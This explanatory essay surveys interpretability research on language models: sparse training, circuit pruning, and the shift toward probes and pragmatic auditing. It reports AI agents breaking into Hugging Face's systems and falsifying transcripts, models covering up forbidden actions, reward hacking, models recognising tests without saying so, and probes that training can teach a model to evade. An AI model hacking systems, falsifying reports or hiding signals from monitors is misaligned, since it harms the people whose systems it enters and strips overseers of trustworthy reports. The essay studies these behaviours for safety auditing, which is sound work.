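By late 2026, this seems to have been the largest language model that anyone had decomposed in full. It is about half the size of GPT-2 small and 1,500 times smaller than a model with 100 billion parameters. If the number of pieces grew in proportion to the weights, that larger model would have

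10¹¹ ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ ÷ 10⁴) ≈ 36 million pieces

which is similar to the 30 million features that Anthropic used for Haiku. Nobody knows whether it would grow that way. In a LessWrong post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. One of the researchers also concedes there that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

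### Experts as ready-made modules

Mixture-of-experts models, such as the Qwen model in Goodfire's neuron study, have a form of modularity by design. An expert adds nothing at tokens where the router doesn't choose it, so an auditor can safely ignore it there. Clusters found in a network's weights have no router to switch them off, so they may contribute at any token.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) uses this structure to describe whole experts instead of neurons. It automatically generates a description of each expert, then tests the expert on prompts designed for it, with prompts designed for other experts as a control. It concludes that experts behave as causally coherent units, unlike the MLPs of dense models. A model with 40 layers of 256 experts, for example, would then need 10,240 descriptions instead of millions.

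But the descriptions would be very coarse. If such a model had 100 billion parameters, nearly all of them in its experts, each description would cover about 10 million parameters, or 200 times as many as the curve circuit has. An auditor might use a description to decide where to look, but someone would still have to work out what happens inside.

Researchers also disagree about how specialised individual experts are. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) summarises growing evidence that experts specialise by function or meaning, starting early in training. It cites work in which switching off individual experts reliably changed a model's behaviour. But it also cites a claim that mixture-of-experts models spread knowledge more widely than dense models, and evidence that abilities depend on many experts working together across layers.

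These findings can all be true, because an expert may be necessary for a behaviour without containing all of it. The router can also make experts look more specialised than they are, as inneratom-ai's clustering test suggested for neurons. An auditor who found an expert for persuasion could switch it off to see whether the model stopped persuading, but would still have to check the other experts, and the attention heads, which run on every token.

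## Training networks to have small, separate circuits

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are separate by design, but each one can still contain millions of tangled weights. Some researchers therefore change how a network trains so that its parts are easier to study. This requires more computing or produces a weaker model.

### Charging for long connections

Brains are strongly modular. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, suggest that this is because long connections between biological neurons take up energy, space and time. Ordinary artificial networks have no such cost. Brain-inspired modular training adds one by giving each neuron a position on a plane and charging for every connection:

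loss = prediction error + λ × Σ d|w|

Here w is a weight, d is the length of the connection, and λ sets the size of the charge. The length is

d = A × (sideways distance) + (gap between layers)

In several experiments, A was 2 and the gap was 0.5. If a layer is one unit wide, the penalty on a connection from one edge to the other is five times that on an equally strong connection between directly aligned neurons. With A = 0, the penalty would make the network sparse but wouldn't keep connections local. Training can get stuck with long connections, so every 200 steps the method tries swapping neurons within a layer. Each neuron keeps its weights, so a swap can shorten connections without changing the network's output.

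One network trained to compute two formulas with no shared inputs split into two unconnected halves. Another learned addition modulo 59 and formed three visible modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters, but two out of three would be enough in a simple majority vote. The result looks more like the circular algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, which adds up several frequencies to separate the right answer from its neighbours. If so, researchers still have to study the three modules together, even though they can see them separately.

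The networks' accuracy on handwritten digits fell only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on one formula rose about tenfold. All of these were toy problems that ran on a laptop chip within two hours.

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether an automatic search then works better. The search looked for the part of a digit classifier that detects circles, by patching between images of 8s and 3s:

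| Training | Gap between circuit's output and network's | Sparsity of circuit | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |
| Sparsity penalty only | 2.34 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| Brain-inspired | 1.27 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |

The circuits were sparser and closer to the full network, but the search was only about 2% faster. Most of the improvement in closeness came from the ordinary sparsity penalty. On a second task, detecting straight lines, that penalty alone did about as well as the full method (1.38 versus 1.33). Swapping neurons raised the memory needed for training by about half.

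### Charging for connections between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, penalise connections between clusters directly. They assign neurons to equal blocks before training and reward the network for keeping its weights inside them:

C = (sum of w² inside clusters) ÷ (sum of all w²)

loss = prediction error − λC

Dividing an ordinary image classifier into two clusters gave a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Trained with the new loss, a small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with almost no weight between clusters.

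Because C squares the weights, weak connections have little effect on it. The six-neuron network from the earlier normalized cut example has 10% of its edge strength between clusters, but its C is 82/84, or 0.98. A network with a high C could therefore still have many weak connections between clusters that matter in combination.

In a classifier of small colour photographs, clusters specialised in particular labels. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. Circuits in the ordinary network were on average 61% larger than those in the clustered network. Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small with its MLP weights divided into four clusters. Most predictions then needed only one or two clusters, whereas many needed three or four after ordinary fine-tuning. But each cluster in an MLP layer still contained 768 neurons, and the attention heads were not clustered.

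In *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Liao (2024) penalised circuit complexity and found that networks began to reuse the same weights and duplicate circuits. This is encouraging because repeated weights allowed one explanation to cover a whole family of curve detectors. Training might be able to create such symmetry even when the task does not produce it.

### Keeping most weights at zero

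OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training language models in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. After each training update, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The program starts with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

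According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), sparse training leaves each neuron with a few dozen connections instead of thousands. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up these scarce connections, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. They divided the model into very small nodes, such as a single neuron or one channel (one number) that an attention head reads. Each node had a switch, and a second round of training set the switches to keep the error on the task low with as few nodes as possible. Nodes that were off stayed at their average activation. The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

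Replacing activations with their averages is a stricter test of a circuit than patching between matched prompts, because patching lets the circuit omit anything the two prompts have in common. In one task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the step that copies it.

At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

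### How a model closes a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for matching the closing mark to the opening one has 12 nodes and nine connections. In these models, an opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, `("` or `('`.

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening token. One produces a signal that is positive for either kind of quotation mark, and the other produces a signal that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
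2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the final position attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the final position.
4. A positive result favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

The table follows these steps for `print("hello`, with invented activations. The query is 1, so the attention score equals the key:

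| Token | Key: any quotation mark | Share of attention | Value: type of mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| `("` | 4 | 0.96 | +1 | +0.96 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The total is +0.96, so the model closes the string with a double quotation mark. If the string had opened with `('`, the value and the total would both be negative.

This account is partly approximate because Gao and colleagues treat the query as a constant. Fixing the query at one value across ordinary code raised the loss by 18% of the amount that removing it did, so the query carries some information that the explanation omits. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels also have 41 connections, 32 of which play no part in closing strings. A full account of the model would have to explain those 32 as well.

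### Predicting an error from a circuit

Another circuit counts brackets to determine whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

Averaging is a poor way to count open brackets because the result depends on the list's length. A nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens has an average of 0.05, while a flat list with one in ten tokens has an average of 0.1. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did. It also made errors when a comment before a flat list contained an unmatched bracket. Dense models of similar ability had the same weakness with long lists. Finding a previously unnoticed error by studying the circuit is better evidence of understanding than a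 faithfulness score.

The published diagram of this circuit shows seven nodes and four connections, but the main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 59 components with another 1,217 connections, because much of what these components did seemed redundant. The researchers think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

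### Size, ability and cost

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed makes circuits smaller and the model better at prediction. The larger model has more places to put its connections, and each neuron has fewer connections. More training data improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

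This suggests that sparse models could grow without becoming unreadable, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge. Most of Gao and colleagues' models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. With GPT-2's usual proportions, a model of that size would have about 400 million weights in its layers, and the sparsest version would have 400,000 nonzero weights.

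Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that their weights are scattered, so they can't use the chip units designed for dense blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second with those units, but only about 60 trillion without them. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones.

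Human time is also a problem. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. If 400,000 weights divided into circuits of nine connections each, and every circuit took a day, one person would need

400,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 44,000 days

or about 180 years of work, even for a small model. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that AI will do much of the analysis, and that sparse circuits will give it simpler parts to describe.

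### Bridges to a dense model

Companies will go on using dense models, so Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse models to them. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back.

Matching activations is not enough, because a small mismatch might matter a lot to later layers. Training therefore also runs hybrids of the two models. In some, the dense model processes the text up to a certain layer, and the sparse model finishes from the translated activations. Others start with the sparse model and finish with the dense one. The training loss adds four terms:

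loss = sparse model's prediction error + translation error + dense-to-sparse error + sparse-to-dense error

The last two measure how far each hybrid's predictions are from the original dense model's.

The researchers tested bridges on a pair of four-layer models. In the sparse model, they found a channel that represents the type of quotation mark. They calculated how the channel's activation would change if a double mark became a single one, translated that change through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit had a weaker effect, making the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" more like one beginning with "while", which should end in a colon.

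These experiments show that a readable channel in the sparse model can identify a direction that matters in the dense one, but not that the dense model computes the quotation mark in the same way. Two models could store the same information in corresponding places but produce it with different circuits.

### Whether a sparse model explains a dense one

The main objection to this research is that an auditor needs to understand the model people are using, and a small readable model is a different network. Gao and colleagues accept that their method cannot fully explain the most capable models, and propose two ways it might still help.

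One approach is to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and use them as a reference for motifs. If dense models contain the same motifs, researchers would know what to look for in them. As preliminary evidence, tokens that are hard for sparse models tend to be hard for dense models too, about as consistently as between two dense models trained from different starting points. But networks can make similar predictions with different algorithms, as the "Clock" and "Pizza" solutions to modular addition show. The shared weakness with long lists is more persuasive evidence, because it follows from a particular mechanism.

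Researchers could answer the objection more directly by building bridges between some of these sparse models and dense ones, but they have so far tested bridges on only two features in tiny models. A bridged sparse model would also have to perform about as well as the dense one, which would again take a lot of compute.

The other proposal is to explain only some of a model's behaviour. Researchers could train a bridged sparse model only on text related to something important, such as deception or refusal. This would require much less computing and might be enough to support a specific safety claim. But researchers would have to collect text that covers the behaviour, and a model that deceives people only in unusual situations might not do so in that text.

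Important behaviour may also need much larger circuits. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on the Alignment Forum post announcing the work, leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in capable models to produce extremely large circuits even if all goes well, and they allow that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

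### Whether the pruned circuits are real

A circuit from a sparse model may not explain how that model works. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar weight-sparse models on simple stories and found smaller circuits than in a dense model on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when" where a pronoun belonged. The program found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, using about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the sensible version of the task. This shows that the program can build a circuit for something the model never learned to do.

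Some pruned circuits also worked differently from the original model. In the full model, one attention head attended to a person's name earlier in the text, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because pruning had kept only value channels that respond to names.

The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. With two male names, only the first rule still gives "him". On prompts with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the 77 circuits that had passed the original test gave it a probability near zero.

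These results do not fully apply to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but now thinks averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning for the results and says they have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. A researcher who helped develop parameter decomposition suggested in reply that an adversary should choose which nodes to remove, as in VPD. It is unclear how much of the 16-fold reduction would remain if OpenAI's comparison were repeated with a stricter test.

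### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether individual weights have a recognisable use in ordinary text, without using pruning. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

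To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They call this the recovery. They then did the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply, to get the inverse. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

For the "import or from" weight, the recovery was 100% and the inverse 0%, so its score was 1. A weight passes at 0.75, provided that its rule applies to no more than half of the text. The share of nonzero MLP weights that passed was:

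| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Nearly all of the apparent successes in the dense models disappeared under repeated tests. Sparse training clearly makes single weights easier to describe, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in these small models still had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights as explained, and conclude that the great majority of all the parameters have explanations. That is true but not very useful, since a zero weight does nothing that needs explaining.

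The percentages vary with the language model that writes the rules, by up to about 30 points on the less strict tests, but the ranking of the four models stays the same. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so some of the unexplained weights may have a clear use that the method cannot express. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does then or how it works with other weights.

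### Making an existing model sparser

Another approach changes the dense model after training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a procedure that removes most of the connections attention makes between tokens while keeping the model's original loss. Circuits that explain most of the model's behaviour on a task then become orders of magnitude smaller. The procedure also makes attention simple enough to trace in attribution graphs, which usually treat attention patterns as fixed.

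This avoids much of the objection to separate sparse models, because a company could use the altered model in place of the original. Matching the original's average loss does not guarantee the same behaviour in rare cases, so the company would have to use the same altered model that an auditor examined. The procedure also leaves the MLPs dense, and they hold about two-thirds of each layer's weights in a standard transformer.

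## Whether the whole model must be understood

Sparse training, attribution graphs and automatic descriptions all leave part of a model unexplained. How much this matters depends on what people need to know. In Olah's hypothetical, the part that handles social reasoning is a thousandth of the model. A probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, is much smaller still. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,097 parameters: one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream, and a threshold.

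Even in 2021, Olah had two fallback aims in case complete understanding proved impossible: to understand a slice of a model, and to catch problems with some probability. By the end of 2026, two leading laboratories had moved towards aims like these.

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that gives financial advice, and an auditor has to check whether it manipulates users. The assistant gives honest advice in every test, but the auditor wants to know whether it would also be honest with a recently widowed customer whom it could frighten into buying something.

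### The ambitious programme

Leo Gao, who led the paper on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The post gives Gao's personal view, not OpenAI's. One argument is that behaviour alone often can't show which explanation is right, for example whether a model is scheming. Gao compares relying on behaviour to fixing software by making it print messages as it runs. Each run reveals a little and can mislead, whereas a proper debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once.

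Gao also argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

Gao also thinks the field can measure progress by testing how faithful its explanations are. On the strictest tests that Gao's colleagues can devise, every existing method scores zero. Gao takes this as a reason to keep tightening the weaker tests, although it also shows that the goal is far away. The next step would be to fully explain a model on the scale of GPT-1, and researchers might learn from that how to explain one like GPT-2. Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible".

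On this view, the auditor would need to know how the assistant chooses its arguments and be sure that nothing elsewhere in the model can override that choice. Even a few unexamined neurons that respond to grief could make the auditor's conclusion wrong.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a slightly lower target, a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Its researchers had by then found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. That would mean they had found about 3% or less.

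Amodei wrote that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", so a scan that usually detected manipulation would still be valuable. But an auditor would need to know how often the scan fails, which is hard to estimate when researchers have not found most of the model's concepts. The missing concepts may not resemble the known ones, and concepts the model seldom uses are probably harder to find.

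### Google DeepMind's change of aim

In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers made sparse autoencoders a lower priority (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). That December, the mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer models and would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe.

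The team now starts with a proxy task, an objective test on which success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal. It first tries simple methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The blogger James Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes the published results. The model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80 it said that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were just the difference between the activations for two sentences, one introducing a fictional scenario and the other a real one:

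v = a(fictional) − a(real)

They then subtracted a multiple of such a direction from the model's activations as it ran:

new activation = old activation − αv

Steering made the model mention tests less often. With some directions, the model took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though the rate was between 0 and 5% in most settings. Random directions had neither effect. The researchers learned something important that the ordinary tests had missed, without explaining any circuits. Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stressed that this simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

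The result doesn't prove that the model was concealing bad intentions. According to Henry, Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the worst of the steered versions took the harmful action no more often than the previous model, which took it about 11% of the time.

DeepMind also changed course because of its own experience. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they needed. In hindsight, Nanda, Engels and colleagues did not know what a given reconstruction error implied about an autoencoder's usefulness. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but these classifiers mostly did not.

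In a LessWrong post, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually left a model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq also pointed out that an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss only slightly.

Near-complete reverse-engineering seemed far out of reach to the DeepMind team. Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who runs the team, and summarised Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The team does not call ambitious work useless or want it to stop, however, and still finds sparse autoencoders helpful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

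### Anthropic's change of aim

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Its main focus had been a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, says that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

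One reason is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, a question Lindsey considers natural for interpretability.

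Some of the team's newer tools are meant to answer that question without tracing a circuit. A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method helped the researchers audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

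This training requires only that the second copy can use the description, not that the description is true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical post, objects that the first copy can invent thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.

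Anthropic has continued to work on decomposition. Its *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes using the connections between features to predict which features will steer a model, and the June update presents a new kind of sparse autoencoder. Both are brief reports of early results, and the June project came from the company's fellowship programme, as did Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons. The October update, however, was about the J++ lens, a tool that lists the concepts a model represents at a given layer but does not break the layer into parts.

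OpenAI may be moving in a different direction. In November 2026, The Information reported that it had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons.

To audit the financial assistant, a researcher might collect examples of honest and manipulative advice and train a probe to tell them apart. The researcher would need to know how well the probe works on new customers and new forms of manipulation. The probe could fail if the assistant manipulated people in a way the examples did not cover, such as slowly building a lonely customer's trust.

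### The complexity objection

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that models have readable mechanisms. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that a large model is a complex system, in which huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections produce behaviour that no single part explains. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain decisions neuron by neuron.

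Their more specific argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights can take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, or about a kilobyte. They doubt that a summary a billion times smaller could capture the model's behaviour, because then the model wouldn't need to be so large. A shorter explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

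This objection is strong against any short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against explanations of single behaviours or a very long explanation that an auditor consults one page at a time, as programmers do with source code. Programmers can work this way because they can usually tell which other parts of a program affect the page they are reading, but researchers seldom know this about a neural network.

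Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of a model's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different collection of text. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to receive fewer resources. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) thinks such criticism is unfair. One of Potts's examples is that the discovery of induction heads led to better language model designs. This is a real benefit, but it made models more capable and not necessarily safer.

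Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. An auditor of the financial assistant might find the pattern that corresponds to honesty, strengthen it, and check that the advice improves. The auditor would not need to explain any circuits, but would need to know that the pattern still tracks honesty when the customer is grieving. A pattern that researchers find by comparing examples is also a compressed description, so the objection about unusual cases applies to this method too.

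*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* takes the objection further, arguing that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in its actual environment. If so, no explanation would predict the agent's behavior more efficiently than testing. The experiment by Karvonen and colleagues gives this some support, since reading a model's activations did not improve predictions.

### Whether the unexamined parts can be bounded

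All three positions have trouble with the parts of a model that nobody has examined. Suppose that the assistant is choosing between an honest reply and a manipulative one, and let the gap be the honest reply's score minus the other's. Treating the contributions as a simple sum,

gap = E + U

where E comes from the parts that the auditor has examined and U from the rest. The assistant stays honest as long as the gap is positive. If the auditor can show that E is always at least 3, the conclusion is safe provided that U never falls below −3.

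Most tests measure the average of U, but the auditor needs a limit on the worst case. Suppose U is zero except in one conversation in 100,000, when it is −5 and the assistant manipulates the customer as a result. The average of U is then only −0.00005, so removing the unexamined parts would hardly change the average result.

Researchers have found such limits only in very small networks, such as those for which Wu and colleagues proved a minimum accuracy. In a larger model, Bushnaq and colleagues used an adversary that broke their own six-piece explanation of one prediction. An adversary can show that an explanation is wrong, but failing to break it doesn't prove that it is right.

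One commenter on Gao's post uses this problem to question whether the ambitious goal makes sense. No one could hold every detail of a model in mind, so perhaps it would be enough to be able to answer any given question about it, with plenty of time. But that would still require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer, which takes knowledge of the whole model. The commenter had hoped that researchers could settle for good arguments instead of proof, but thinks backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make even that difficult. And if the ambitious researchers accept incomplete arguments, it is not clear how their goal differs from the pragmatic one.

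The commenter still wants ambitious research to continue, because it may produce new tools and may work on future systems. So the two camps may disagree more about how to allocate researchers than about which research is worthwhile.

The same problem affects Olah's idea of understanding one slice, because everything outside the slice belongs to U.

### Whether simple tools are enough

Olah's other fallback, catching problems with some probability, does not require a limit on U. If a monitor catches each manipulative conversation with probability p, and its successes are independent, the chance that it catches at least one in n is

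1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 10% chance of detecting each manipulative conversation, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 96% chance of detecting at least one of 30. Even a poor monitor could therefore expose an assistant that manipulates people regularly. But a monitor's mistakes may not be independent. If it cannot recognise a particular kind of manipulation, it will miss every case of it, however many there are.

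Nanda told 80,000 Hours about becoming "a big convert to probes", and called them simple and boring but effective. Probes can also work on a behaviour that worries AI companies called reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. Researchers at Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect it as it happens (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). Goodfire uses these simple probes alongside its work on explaining individual neurons.

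A probe is more likely to fail if something pushes the model to avoid it. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe stopped catching anything. The attackers needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training, and developers have both. If developers train a model until the probe stops flagging anything, the model may learn to hide the signal instead of changing its behaviour. Another commenter on Gao's post considers this the main limit on pragmatic methods and hopes deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause of a problem.

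Nanda's answer, which Henry quotes, is that interpretability should be one layer among several. Suppose that a monitor of the assistant's written reasoning misses 20% of manipulative conversations and a probe misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

or 10%. If the probe detects only cases that the other monitor already catches, the combination still misses 20%. A probe that is mediocre on its own can therefore be worth having, provided that it fails in different cases.

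Written reasoning can also mislead in ways a probe might avoid. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, the evaluator METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions anyone reading the model's activations.

The evidence favours starting with a probe when auditing a model for manipulation, because the auditor already knows what to look for and can collect examples. Simple tools help much less with problems nobody has thought of, and finding those was the original reason for wanting to understand the whole model.

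### How much time there is

People who agree that time is short can still draw different conclusions. In 2025, Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing advanced models within five to ten years, but thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Amodei therefore called for much more interpretability research, and for export controls on chips that might provide another year or two. Lindsey's team chose work that should produce results sooner, because of pressing present-day problems.

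In a November 2026 lecture that Henry quotes, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a real risk that AI could be broadly superhuman in roughly six months to two years. If AI advances that quickly, a programme that needs a decade of human work will finish too late to help with the systems that matter most.

Defenders of the ambitious programme have two replies. The first, made in a comment on the DeepMind post, is that nobody can plan a scientific breakthrough by working backwards from its uses. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. This is a good argument for letting some researchers follow their curiosity, but it gives no reason to expect the breakthrough in time.

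The other reply is that AI could do much of the work. A supporter of Gao's position suggests judging a research programme by whether it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. That labour might make the ten years much shorter. But agents can already run experiments much faster than people can check them, so the ambitious programme could finish within a few years only if automatic checks became reliable enough to replace most human review.
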